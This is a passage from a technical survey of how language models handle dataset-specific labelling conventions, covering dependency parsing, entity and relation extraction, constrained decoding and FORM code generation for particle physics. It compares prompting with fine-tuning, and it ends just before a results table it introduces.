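The fine-tuned Gemma beat five-shot Gemini on both scores in four languages: Efik, Hausa, Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa. The Kinyarwanda and isiXhosa treebanks have particularly unusual labels. Kinyarwanda has its possessives, and isiXhosa has a relation called `comp:cleft` that accounts for 109 of every 1,000 words, against fewer than 4 in any other treebank. The isiXhosa treebank also has 69 relations, 46 of which occur at most ten times. Fine-tuning seems to have helped most where the annotators' choices were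 hardest to guess, though Efik shows it can also help with a language the models know poorly.

Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules*, tested eight languages with small treebanks under ordinary UD labels, two of which are also in AfriSUD. With five demonstrations, GPT-4o reached an LAS of 68.2 in Nigerian Pidgin and 45.5 in Yorùbá. In AfriSUD, the same model scored 34.1 and 34.3. The languages alone therefore don't explain the AfriSUD scores. The labels weren't the only difference between the studies. Ginn and Palmer also used different sentences, listed the permitted relations, chose demonstrations that resembled the test sentence, and added examples of how its words behaved in the training data.

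In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash roughly matched the best trained parsers in Erzya and Komi Zyrian, two languages of Russia with few speakers. Its LAS was 69.6 against the parsers' 69.8 in Erzya, and 65.9 against 65.6 in Komi Zyrian. Prompting can evidently work in a rare language when the labels are familiar. However, these treebanks are public, so the test trees may have been in Gemini's training data.

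Arabic is the opposite case, a common language with a less common set of labels. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) used the Columbia Arabic Treebank's scheme and put its short list of relations and its attachment rules in the prompt. With no demonstrations, GPT-5.2 reached an LAS of 72.8, compared with 16.5 on AfriSUD. Stating the labels probably explains part of the difference, but the model's better Arabic and the shorter list of relations may also contribute.

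Adel and colleagues also asked models for 14 grammatical features of each Arabic word, and some of Gemini 3 Flash's errors were clearly due to differences in convention. For example, the Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but behaves as a masculine plural. Gemini often gave the gender and number of such words based on how they behave, but the dataset labels them by form. On grammatical case, Gemini trailed the trained system by 3.1 points. When the researchers excluded words that annotators had marked "undefined", the two systems came within 0.2 points of each other.

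These results suggest that unfamiliar labels caused much of the zero-shot failure on AfriSUD, while limited knowledge of the language mattered most in Efik. A clean test would annotate the same sentences under a familiar and an unfamiliar scheme, in both a common and a rare language, with otherwise identical prompts, but none of these studies does this.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Adel and colleagues varied the demonstrations they gave to Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. Without demonstrations, its LAS was 28.9. Ten random sentences raised it to 62.2, and the ten whose spelling most resembled the test sentence raised it to 74.0. The ten least similar sentences showed the output format just as clearly but raised it only to 34.2, so the format alone does not explain the larger gains. A single closely matching sentence raised it to 61.5, about as much as ten random ones.

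Similar spelling may matter because Arabic words carry much of their grammar in prefixes and suffixes. For English, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, a study from October, looked for similar grammar directly. Their method has four steps:

1. A trained tagger predicts the tags of the test sentence. The language model never sees these tags.
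2. The program discards training sentences whose length differs by more than 30%, or by more than three words if that allows a wider range.
3. It describes each remaining sentence with 306 numbers, mostly the frequencies of single tags and of pairs of neighbouring tags.
4. It puts the three sentences with the most similar numbers into the prompt, along with their trees.

The researchers ran two open models on all 2,077 test sentences of the English Web Treebank. Every prompt that asked for a first parse listed the main Universal Dependencies relations.

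| Prompt | LAS, gpt-oss-120b | LAS, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| The same three demonstrations every time | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Three with the most similar meaning | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Three with the most similar tag pattern | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| One worked example, with reasoning before the answer | 70.0 | 61.7 |
| The parse from the row above, revised by the model | 70.4 | 63.6 |
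| Stanza, trained on the treebank | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Choosing by tag pattern beat choosing by meaning by 1.9 points on one model and 2.7 on the other, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The length filter may explain part of the gain, because only the tag-pattern method used it.

The best demonstrations helped with only some conventions. On possessives such as "her" in "her car", Qwen's LAS was 84.2 with demonstrations chosen by tag pattern and 61.2 with those chosen by meaning. Neither model scored above 7% on `obl:unmarked`, a relation for phrases such as "last week" that modify a verb without a preposition. The prompt listed `obl` but not this subtype, and the scoring gave no credit for plain `obl`.

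Most of the remaining gap to Stanza came from attaching words to the wrong heads. With the best demonstrations, the models' UAS was 80.4 and 82.1, against 90.7 for Stanza. At least 96.5% of the responses in every condition were valid trees, so malformed output was not the cause. English and UD are also about as well covered online as a language and a labelling scheme can be. Blevins and colleagues had found 155 lines from this treebank's test portion in the Pile when checking just one tag. Any exposure gpt-oss and Qwen had to the treebank in training was not enough for them to reproduce its trees.

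Written rules helped less than examples. Ginn and Palmer gave GPT-4o the guidelines that human UD annotators use, which they expected to work best. Without demonstrations, the guidelines worked slightly better than a bare list of labels. Rules that GPT-4o wrote after studying five parsed sentences helped more, but both advantages disappeared when the prompt included five demonstrations. The guidelines may require knowledge of the language that the model lacks, or the model may be poor at applying them.

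### Working in steps and training

Without training, asking a model to reason before it answers had mixed results. In the study by Afridi and colleagues, it raised gpt-oss's score by 5.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.2, compared with the prompt that had no demonstrations. The reasoning prompts also included one worked example, so the reasoning may account for only part of gpt-oss's gain.

Matsuda and colleagues combined steps with fine-tuning. Their models wrote a plain table with one row per word in three passes: first the tags, then the heads, then the relations. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the 12,544 training sentences of the English Web Treebank, reached an LAS of 91.4 when it wrote everything in one pass, 93.1 in two passes and 93.5 in three. The one-pass score was already about level with the 91.5 of UDPipe 2.0, a conventional parser. Most of the performance therefore came from fine-tuning,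 and the steps added about 2 points.

The table also seems to have helped. Llama-3.1-8B reached 90.2 with an earlier method that fine-tuned models to write trees as nested brackets. It reached 93.1 with the table and the three steps, although LoRA trained slightly fewer weights. Gemma-2-9B did best, reaching 94.1 after LoRA trained 27 million added weights, about 0.3% of the model's size. Among models trained on one language at a time, those using the table and the three steps had the highest LAS in all 17 languages tested.

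Tagging accuracy was high from the start of training, while accuracy on heads and relations rose gradually. Matsuda and colleagues infer that the models already knew how to tag and had to learn to parse. The gradual rise could also mean that the models knew the grammar and were learning UD's way of writing it down.

The training carried over unevenly. On four languages outside its training set, a Gemma-2-9B model trained on all 17 languages at once scored 86.3 LAS in Greek and 82.1 in Swedish, but only 55.2 in Hindi and 53.5 in Turkish. Its UAS in Hindi was 72.9, so nearly 18% of the words had the right head but the wrong relation. Neither Hindi nor Turkish is rare, and the model had seen UD labels in more than 180,000 sentences. Treebanks may apply the same labels differently, but the model also tagged only 77% of Hindi words correctly, which suggests that labels were not the only problem.

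### How much of the gap closed

The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between a model's zero-shot LAS and a trained parser's LAS each remedy closed. The trained parser is Stanza for AfriSUD and English, and CamelParser for Arabic.

| Test | Model | Remedy | LAS before and after | Trained parser | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriSUD | GPT-5.2 | Five random demonstrations | 16.5 → 52.5 | 77.5 | 59% |
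| AfriSUD | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five random demonstrations | 42.4 → 59.2 | 77.5 | 48% |
| AfriSUD | Gemma-3-12B | Five random demonstrations | 2.9 → 33.9 | 77.5 | 42% |
| AfriSUD | Gemma-3-12B | Fine-tuning | 2.9 → 58.0 | 77.5 | 74% |
| English | Qwen2.5-72B | Three fixed demonstrations | 62.9 → 65.3 | 88.0 | 10% |
| English | Qwen2.5-72B | Three chosen by tag pattern | 62.9 → 73.2 | 88.0 | 41% |
| Arabic | GPT-5.2 | Ten chosen by spelling | 72.8 → 85.0 | 89.3 | 74% |
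| Arabic | Gemini 3 Flash | Ten chosen by spelling | 78.3 → 88.2 | 89.3 | 90% |

After fine-tuning, the models of Matsuda and colleagues outperformed the conventional parsers in English. Fine-tuning didn't close the whole gap in the African languages, where Gemma had far fewer training sentences per language and its pretraining had presumably covered the languages less well.

The Arabic results are the strongest evidence for prompting, but they required a large treebank. To find ten good demonstrations for each test sentence, Adel and colleagues drew on about two thirds of the treebank's 9,397 training sentences. Anyone who has that many trees can train a parser instead. CamelParser is free to use and ran at least 1,000 times faster than Gemini.

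No system is likely to reach 100, because annotators disagree with each other. Before they settled their differences, the two Kinyarwanda annotators in AfriSUD gave the same head and relation to only 76.0% of words. Agreement in Runyankore was 94.7%, while Gemini scored 69.6 with five demonstrations and Stanza 80.7, so system errors account for most of the shortfall there. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are several releases behind those of December 2026, and the later models may need fewer demonstrations to reach the same scores.

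## Extracting entities and relations under a dataset's own labels

Entity extraction means finding the items a text mentions, such as people, drugs or places, and giving each one a type. Relation extraction means naming the connection between two of them. The output is simpler than a graph or a tree, but each dataset has its own rules for what counts as an entity and what to call each relation. An answer can therefore match the meaning of a sentence and still score zero because it doesn't follow those rules.

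### Two correct answers for one sentence

The sentence "Ada Lee said she founded Acme in 1998" has different correct answers in different datasets.

| Question | Answer in one dataset | Answer in another |
|---|---|---|
| Which words refer to a person? | CoNLL 2003: "Ada Lee" | ACE 2005: "Ada Lee" and "she" |
| How is Acme related to 1998? | TACRED: `org:founded` | REBEL: `inception` |

*GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule about pronouns as an example to argue that a label's name does not define a task. The relation names differ because TACRED has its own list of 41 relations, while REBEL takes its names from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

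CoNLL 2003 labels only names as persons, while ACE 2005 also labels pronouns. If a text mentions a person once as "Ada Lee" and once as "she", a model that tags both has an F1 of 67% on persons under the CoNLL rules, because half of its answers are wrong. A model that tags only "Ada Lee" has the same F1 under the ACE rules, because it misses half of the mentions. A model that answers `inception` on TACRED gets no credit for that relation, because TACRED uses a different name for it. The usual score for relation extraction gives no credit for a correct link with the wrong name, unlike the unlabelled score in dependency parsing.

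### A small trained model against GPT-5.4 and Claude

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) measured how much training on a dataset's own labels helps. They gave each model a sentence with two marked entities and asked for the relation between them, so the models did not have to find the entities. Seven of the nine datasets come from news, Wikipedia and web text, and the other two from biographies and fiction.

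They fine-tuned five open models with 360 million to 3 billion weights, using LoRA on up to 200,000 examples pooled from several datasets. They compared these models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered zero-shot, and with RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on each dataset separately. RoBERTa is an older language model, here with 125 million weights, that picks a label from a fixed list instead of writing text.

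The table gives micro-F1 over every relation class except "no relation", but still penalises a model for naming a relation where the dataset has none. The Qwen2.5-0.5B column reports results from two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on the general datasets and one on the literary ones.

| Dataset | Relations | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
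| GIDS | 4 | 0.883 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 9 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.792 | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| TACRED | 41 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.531 | 0.445 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.547 |
| **Average of the seven** | | **0.828** | **0.826** | **0.693** | **0.662** |
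| Biographical | 9 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.832 | 0.725 |
| PG-Fiction | 137 | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.324 | 0.334 |

Qwen, with half a billion weights, beat both frontier models on every dataset. RoBERTa also beat them on every dataset, and its average almost matched Qwen's, so the advantage came from training on the datasets and had little to do with how the model produces its answer.

GPT-5.4 fell furthest behind on datasets with many labels. It trailed Qwen by 6.7 to 14.6 points on the six datasets with at most 41 relations, and by 16.5 to 37.1 points on the three with 96 or more. Among the fine-tuned models, Christou and Tsoumakas found almost no correlation between the number of relations and the score. This pattern would arise if the frontier models understood the sentences but had to guess which of several similar labels the annotators preferred. Long lists may also be harder to use for other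 reasons.

PG-Fiction is the clearest case of guessing. GPT-4o labelled the dataset, and although its instructions allowed 48 relations, it invented 90 more and used them in only 2.3% of the cases that had a relation. When Christou and Tsoumakas scored only the official 48, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.324 to 0.440, while the fine-tuned Qwen's rose only from 0.695 to 0.704. GPT-5.4 had probably often picked one of the extra labels, since nothing in its prompt indicated that they were rare.

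Qwen's score of 0.83 also depends on demonstrations. That copy of the model was trained and tested with two solved examples in every prompt, whereas the frontier models saw none. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested Qwen without demonstrations, it averaged 0.714, only slightly above GPT-5.4, and scored lower than GPT-5.4 on TACRED, SemEval and GIDS. A larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 0.821 without demonstrations and beat both frontier models on all seven general datasets. Fine-tuning therefore still has an advantage when no model sees demonstrations, but the case for a model as small as Qwen is weaker than the 0.83 suggests.

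### The prompt behind the frontier scores

Christou and Tsoumakas told GPT-5.4 and Claude to output exactly one label from a list, then gave them the sentence and the two entities. The list named the dataset's labels without defining them, and the prompt included no solved examples. They left the reasoning settings at their defaults, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning, and limited each answer to 64 tokens. They collected the answers in April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

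These models would almost certainly have scored higher with a better prompt. On CoNLL04, the types of the two entities fully determine the relation. For example, two locations always have the relation `Located_In`, and an organisation and a location always have `OrgBased_In`. A five-line lookup table therefore scores 1.000 without using the sentence. GPT-5.4 received the entity types and scored 0.926, so it was missing the rule rather than the ability to read. Adding those five lines to the prompt would probably have fixed most of its errors.

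The other datasets have no such shortcut, and the study did not test the frontier models with demonstrations or definitions. In dependency parsing, five random demonstrations more than tripled GPT-5.2's labelled score on the African treebanks. A similar gain here could close much of the gap, but two or five examples might give the model little information about a list of 96 relations. Christou and Tsoumakas describe their protocol as minimal and do not claim that small models are inherently better. They do show that a frontier model given only a list of label names does worse than a small model trained on the labels.

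### Zeros that do not measure ability

Some models in the study scored close to zero because their answers were in the wrong form. Christou and Tsoumakas also queried Gemini 2.5 Pro but left it out of the comparison because fewer than 11% of its answers on the general datasets were labels from the list. Its accuracy on those datasets was therefore below 11%, however well it understood the sentences. The 64-token limit is a plausible cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and may have run out of tokens before it reached a label.

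One fine-tuned model, SmolLM3-3B, scored zero on all nine datasets because it printed the marker that opens its reasoning where the label should have been. Switching off the reasoning raised the score to 0.18. Another copy, trained on the same data mixture but with two demonstrations in each prompt, averaged 0.78, so neither 0 nor 0.18 was a good measure of what the model could learn from that data.

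Qwen2.5-3B failed in a different way. After training on seven datasets at once without demonstrations, it often answered with another dataset's labels, such as Wikidata names on TACRED, where it scored 0.031. It averaged 0.277, while the version with two demonstrations averaged 0.824. The demonstrations seem to have led the model to use the right dataset's labels, which the list of permitted labels in the prompt had not done.

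All of these results would look like a lack of ability in a table that gave only F1. Checking the share of valid answers and reading a few outputs both help to identify them. A low share means that F1 can't show whether the model would otherwise do well, but it doesn't prove that the model would.

### Annotation guidelines

Human annotators work from guidelines that define each label and list exceptions. When a model has only the label names, the obvious remedy is to give it those guidelines. Sainz and colleagues tried this with Code-LLaMA, an open model whose smallest version has 7 billion weights. They wrote each label as a short piece of Python code, with a definition and a few typical examples in the comments. They fine-tuned the model on nine datasets, mostly of news and biomedical text, and tested it on others.

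During training, the labels were shuffled, some were left out, and their names were sometimes replaced with placeholders such as `LABEL_1`, so that the model could not rely on the names alone. A control model was trained on the same data but saw no definitions or examples. On datasets that neither model had trained on, the control averaged 42.3 F1 and the model with guidelines averaged 55.3. Removing only the short list of typical examples lowered the average to 49.9, so the examples accounted for a good part of the gain.

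The guidelines made almost no difference on the datasets used in training, where the average was 73.0 with them and 73.3 without. Those models had already learned the conventions from thousands of labelled sentences. Similarly, Christou and Tsoumakas's fine-tuned models scored 3.2 points higher on average when the prompt did not list the permitted labels.

The guidelines helped most with ambiguous names. In one dataset "Task" means a research problem in AI, and F1 on that label rose from 2.7 to 63.9. They barely helped with "Scientist", where F1 rose from 2.1 to 5.8, because the model kept labelling scientists as persons. They also failed on "Time", where F1 rose from 1.4 to 3.5. The model tagged years, as the guidelines for that label instruct, but the annotators had not. No prompt based on the written rules could have fixed that error, but labelled examples would have shown how the annotators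 used the label.

It is less clear that a model needs special training to follow guidelines. Sainz and colleagues argue that it does, citing a test in which GPT-3.5 received definitions in its prompt and scored around 20 on texts about music and politics. But *GUIDEX* (De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, which ran on the same family of models, at 66.6 and 68.5 on those two datasets. Different teams produced the two sets of figures using different prompts, and the gap of more than 40 points suggests that the low scores reflected the set-up at least as much as the model.

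De La Fuente and colleagues also tried to avoid the cost of human labelling. They used a large Llama model to summarise each of about 10,000 educational web pages, organise the content into records, write guidelines for the types of record it found, and label the page accordingly. The resulting dataset had 28,677 different labels. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on this dataset, on human-labelled data from other datasets, or on both, and then tested it on seven datasets whose training sentences it had not seen.

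| Fine-tuning data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| Machine-made guidelines and labels | 37.1 |
| Human-labelled data from other datasets | 62.8 |
| Both, one after the other | 64.2 |

Most of the improvement came from human-labelled data, even though none of it belonged to the test datasets. The starting score of 30.1 probably understates what prompting can do, because the researchers used the version of Llama without instruction tuning. Adding machine-made data to the human data helped with specific labels, raising the score for "Scientist" from 38.4 to 51.2. It did not help with "Other", which fell from 16.0 to 13.0 on the music dataset. A catch-all label like this has no fixed definition, because its meaning depends on which other labels the dataset has.

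These experiments used models with at most 34 billion parameters. They show that definitions provide useful information about unfamiliar labels, but not how much of the gap a 2026 frontier model would close with the definitions in its prompt.

### Longer instructions and the errors that remain

Guidelines can be part of a much more detailed prompt. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, built one for two extraction datasets, PV-Miner and SciERC, with six parts:

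1. Marked sections that separate the role, the task, the labels and the output requirements.
2. Rules written with experts for telling similar labels apart.
3. A fixed order in which to analyse the text, choose labels and check links.
4. Rules for using information about the text, such as its source, to narrow the choice of labels.
5. An exact description of a valid output.
6. A final check before the model answers.

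Fodeh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to answer this prompt and examined the remaining mistakes. Many outputs had the right format and were mostly correct, but contained a similar label in place of the right one, a slightly wrong stretch of text, or a link to the wrong entity. The correct and incorrect outputs might differ by only a few tokens.

To target those tokens, they added another round of training on pairs of outputs, one correct and one with a small error. They based 60% of the errors on the model's own confusions and 40% on cases that experts had found ambiguous. Direct preference optimisation, the most common method for such training, raises the probability of the whole correct output relative to the whole wrong one, but it can do this while lowering the probability of a rare but correct label. Their version adds a penalty when the model gives a correct token too low a probability.

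On SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts, this training improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores were also 14.71% higher than those of the strongest frontier models in the comparison. Both figures are relative, so a gain of 11.59% would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.67. The training was added on top of the detailed prompt, so these gains don't measure what the prompt contributed. They suggest that a model with expert rules in its prompt and ordinary fine-tuning can still confuse similar labels.

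### Forcing the output to be valid

Constrained decoding prevents format errors. Before the model generates each token, a separate program determines which tokens could come next in a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides each permitted token's probability by the sum of the permitted tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 1. As a result, brackets always close and every label comes from the dataset's list.

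The program checks the form of the answer and knows nothing about the sentence. Suppose that a model must name the relation between Acme and 1998 under TACRED's rules, and that it gives these probabilities to the first word of its answer:

| First word | Probability | Permitted? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inception` | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| `no` (as in `no_relation`) | 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
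| `org` (as in `org:founded`) | 0.04 | Yes | 0.40 |

The model identified the correct relation but used another dataset's name for it. The constraint rules out that name, and the most probable remaining answer is that there is no relation, which is valid but still wrong. This answer may even be less useful than the invalid one, because a person reading `inception` would have recognized the relation.

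A valid answer can also contradict another valid answer. This happens when a system asks for the parts of a structure separately. Joint inference, the method that Pauk and Pacheco used on tweets, avoids such contradictions by choosing the best-scoring combination that obeys the rules. For "Ford hired Lee", a model might give "Ford" a probability of 0.6 of being a person and 0.4 of being an organisation. Asked separately about the relation, it might give `works_for` 0.9 and `sibling_of` 0.1. Taking the best answer to each question makes Lee an employee of a person, which the dataset's rules forbid. The permitted combinations have these scores:

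- organisation and `works_for`: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- person and `sibling_of`: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The program chooses the first, so the confident answer about the relation corrects the uncertain one about the type. Dan Roth and Wen-tau Yih used this approach in the 2004 work that CoNLL04 comes from.

The result depends on the model's scores. If the model had given `sibling_of` 0.7 and `works_for` 0.3, the same calculation would have chosen a person and `sibling_of`, by 0.42 to 0.12. Both labels would have been wrong, even though they are consistent with each other. Joint inference is most useful when a dataset has strict rules about which parts go together and the model gets most of those parts right, but it can't supply a convention that the rules leave out.

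### Nine models before and after training

*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested constrained decoding and fine-tuning on the same nine open models. The models had to extract entities from Japanese case reports about rare diseases. The dataset, iCorpus, has 113 categories, many of which record whether a finding concerns the patient or someone else and whether it is present or absent.

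The prompt listed 109 of the label names, without definitions or solved examples. Some, such as `item`, `info` and `detail`, give little idea of what to tag. In the constrained runs, a program forced the output into the right format and allowed only the listed labels. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,672 sentences. The table gives F1 on 433 test sentences. An entity counted as found if its label was right and its text at least partly matched.

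| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, constrained | Fine-tuned, 900-token limit | Fine-tuned, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.273 | 0.270 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.829 | 0.911 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.319 | 0.308 | 0.830 | 0.907 |
| SIP-jmed-13B (medical) | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.822 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.817 | 0.894 |
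| LLM-jp-4-32B | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.890 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-13B | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.819 | 0.882 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.781 | 0.833 |

Constrained decoding changed the scores of seven models by at most 1.4 points. It hurt the two models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the constraint also applied to the reasoning. One of these, LLM-jp-4-32B, fell to zero. When Han and colleagues constrained only its final answer, it scored 0.172, slightly more than without any constraint.

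Format errors were therefore not the main problem for most of the models. MedGemma returned a readable list for every sentence even without constraints, and about 97% of its entities had a label from the prompt. But only 45% of those entities were right, and it found only 27% of the entities in the reference annotation.

Fine-tuning raised every model above 0.83. The smallest model went from 0.017 to 0.833, about level with two fine-tuned older BERT-type models (0.836 and 0.841). After training, the medical models did about as well as similar general models (0.908 for MedGemma and 0.907 for Gemma, 0.911 for Med42 and 0.914 for Llama), so a lack of medical knowledge does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The models probably learned from the training sentences which phrases to tag and how to label them, which the label names alone did not convey.

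However, the study has no few-shot condition, so it compares fine-tuning with a very sparse prompt. The test sentences contain about 30 entities on average, so even one solved example would have given the models dozens of labelled phrases. The score also doesn't show whether a model missed a phrase or found it but mislabelled it. Han and colleagues warn that the zero-shot and fine-tuned runs differed in other settings, such as maximum answer length.

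With an output limit of 900 tokens, all nine fine-tuned models scored below the BERT models. With a limit of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, eight of the nine scored above them, although their weights were the same. About a fifth of the test sentences had so many entities that the shorter limit cut off the answer, and those sentences contained about half of all the entities. The limit didn't affect BERT, which labels the words in place instead of writing out a list.

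Some labelling conventions remained difficult after training. Fine-tuned Med42 found 94% of the numerical values labelled `value-patient` but only 22% of the 63 in the test set labelled `value-others`. For example, the model labelled the "3" in a formula for converting blood test results as `value-patient`, but the annotators had labelled it `value-others` because it was part of the formula and not a measurement.

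## Writing programs in FORM, a language for particle physics

FORM is a programming language for rearranging very long formulas, and theoretical physicists use it to calculate what happens when particles collide. Few people outside that field write it, so language models were probably trained on far less FORM than Python. FORM also allows a stricter test than labelled text, because a computer can run a model's program and compare the output with a known answer.

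Physicists usually break such a calculation into Feynman diagrams, each representing one contribution to the result. The combined formula may have millions or even billions of terms. FORM can handle a formula this long because it keeps intermediate results on disk instead of in memory. *FORM Version 5.0*, a paper by the language's developers (Davies, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), lists ten software packages that extend FORM or use it internally. The source code and manual are public, so a large collection of web text probably contains some FORM code.

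*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested open models with up to 756 billion weights on FORM, then trained one with 8 billion. It compares documentation with fine-tuning on the same small model, a comparison that few of the studies of graphs, trees and labels made.

### A seven-line program

This short FORM program is a lightly rearranged version of an example from Chargeishvili:

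```
Indices alpha, beta;
Vectors k, l;
Local E = k(alpha) * l(beta) * g_(1, alpha, beta);
Trace4, 1;
contract;
Print;
.end
```

The first two lines declare two indices and two vectors, and the third defines the expression E. In E, `g_(1, alpha, beta)` is the product of two gamma matrices, which are 4×4 matrices from the equation that describes electrons and quarks. The 1 puts both matrices in the same chain. The factors `k(alpha)` and `l(beta)` are components of the two vectors.

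`Trace4, 1;` takes the trace of chain 1, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product matrix. The manual's chapter on gamma matrices, which the Linux distribution Debian carries as *gamma.tex*, supplies the two facts behind this step:

1. The product of two gamma matrices plus the same product in reverse order equals 2·d(alpha, beta) times the unit matrix, where d is 1 if the indices are equal and 0 if they are not.
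2. The unit matrix has a trace of 4.

Reversing the order of two matrices doesn't change the trace of their product. Twice the trace is therefore 2·d(alpha, beta)·4, and the trace is 4·d(alpha, beta). Each index now appears twice in E, so FORM sums over its values, and only the terms in which alpha equals beta remain. These add up to four times the scalar product of k and l, so the program prints `E = 4*k.l`.

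Several of these rules would surprise a Python programmer. Every name must be declared with a type. Built-in objects, such as `g_`, end in an underscore, and Vermaseren, Kaneko and colleagues (2018) warn in *FORM version 4.2 Reference manual* that users' own names may not contain one. Names like `total_sum`, which are common in Python, break this rule. FORM also has no built-in command for derivatives, integrals or determinants, so calling a plausible function such as `diff_()` will not work.

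FORM also executes programs in an unusual order. It collects statements into a module and runs them only when it reaches a line that starts with a full stop, such as `.sort` or `.end` (according to another chapter of the manual, Debian's *module.tex*). Within a module, declarations come first, then definitions, then operations. When FORM runs the module, it passes each term of each expression through all the operations in turn.

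This can produce a wrong answer without any error message. When Chargeishvili asked the trained model to build a sum of powers with a loop, the model wrote a program with these lines at its centre:

```
#do i = 1, 5
  Local E = E + x^`i';
#enddo
```

In Python, the equivalent loop would add up x, x², x³, x⁴ and x⁵. In FORM, each new definition of E in the same module replaces the previous one, so the program runs but prints only x⁵. A `.sort` inside the loop would end the module after each step and give the full sum.

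### Asking without documentation

The study has four benchmarks with 840 tasks in total:

- **664-Deterministic** has 664 computations whose instructions specify the symbols, expressions and operations.
- **Instruct-100** has 100 open instructions that state a goal and leave the details to the model.
- **Tutorial-44** has 44 programs from a FORM tutorial, with instructions in plain English.
- **Open-32** has 32 longer tasks that are self-contained and closer to general symbolic programming.

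A model had one attempt at each task. It saw no solved examples and could not run its program before submitting it.

When tested on Instruct-100 without documentation, no model wrote a program that ran. Four models were also tested on Tutorial-44 without documentation, and none of their programs ran either. Chargeishvili concludes that the training text of current models contains almost no FORM, if any.

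The Open-32 results qualify that conclusion. Of the 22 tasks whose answers FORM could check, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved nine without documentation, GLM-5.2 eight and GLM-5.3 seven. These tasks required knowledge of FORM as well as algebra, because the models had to write declarations and commands that FORM accepts. Chargeishvili attributes the difference from Instruct-100 and Tutorial-44 to the type of task, since those two depend more on idioms peculiar to FORM. The largest models had learned enough FORM for some ordinary algebra, so coverage of the language seems to have been low and uneven rather than absent.

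A score of exactly zero on 100 tasks is still surprising for models that could do this. Some of the tasks, such as the sum of powers, need only a few lines. The five Instruct-100 instructions that Chargeishvili prints do not name FORM. If the rest of the prompt did not name it either, a model would have had to guess the language and might well have answered in Python. Documentation would then have helped partly by showing which language to use.

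### Generating and checking the training data

Since few FORM programs with written instructions exist, Chargeishvili had a language model produce them. The study divides the language into 16 features, such as gamma-matrix traces and pattern matching, at three levels of difficulty. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a model with 304 billion weights, wrote about 10,000 candidate programs across the resulting 48 categories. Each candidate then went through four checks:

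1. A filter rejected instructions with words such as "suitable" or "appropriate", which leave room for different outputs.
2. FORM ran the program. If it failed, the pipeline could return the error message for a repair attempt.
3. Another filter rejected programs that printed nothing or a trivial result such as 0 or 1.
4. A second language model, GLM-5.2, judged whether the program did what the instruction asked. Its prompt included a list of real FORM functions and common mistakes.

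Removing duplicates left 2,465 examples. Chargeishvili added 1,050 open-ended tasks based on programs from the manual and the tutorial, 43 programs copied from the tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language, for a total of 4,633. In 355 of these examples, the prompt included part of a syntax guide so that the model would learn to use one.

The second check strictly tests whether a program runs, but it does not show that the program is correct. Only GLM-5.2 checked whether the generated programs did what their instructions described, and it also makes mistakes in FORM. The questions and answers had no programs to run, so only another model checked them.

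Chargeishvili fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the 4,633 examples using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen original weights as 4-bit numbers. The added weights numbered about 0.5% of the model's own, and training them took about 35 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The resulting model, FORM-8B, writes its program without reasoning first.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

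Chargeishvili checked whether a program was right by having FORM subtract the program's result from the reference result. If the difference is zero, the answer counts as correct, even if the two formulas are written differently, as `b*b` and `b^2` are. This stricter test covers 89 tasks in Instruct-100, 41 in Tutorial-44 and 22 in Open-32, because the other tasks have no single correct output or print no result to compare.

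The table gives percentages. FORM-8B and the untrained Qwen3-8B had no documentation. The other models had the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt. The exceptions are the Open-32 results for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4, which come from runs without the guide.

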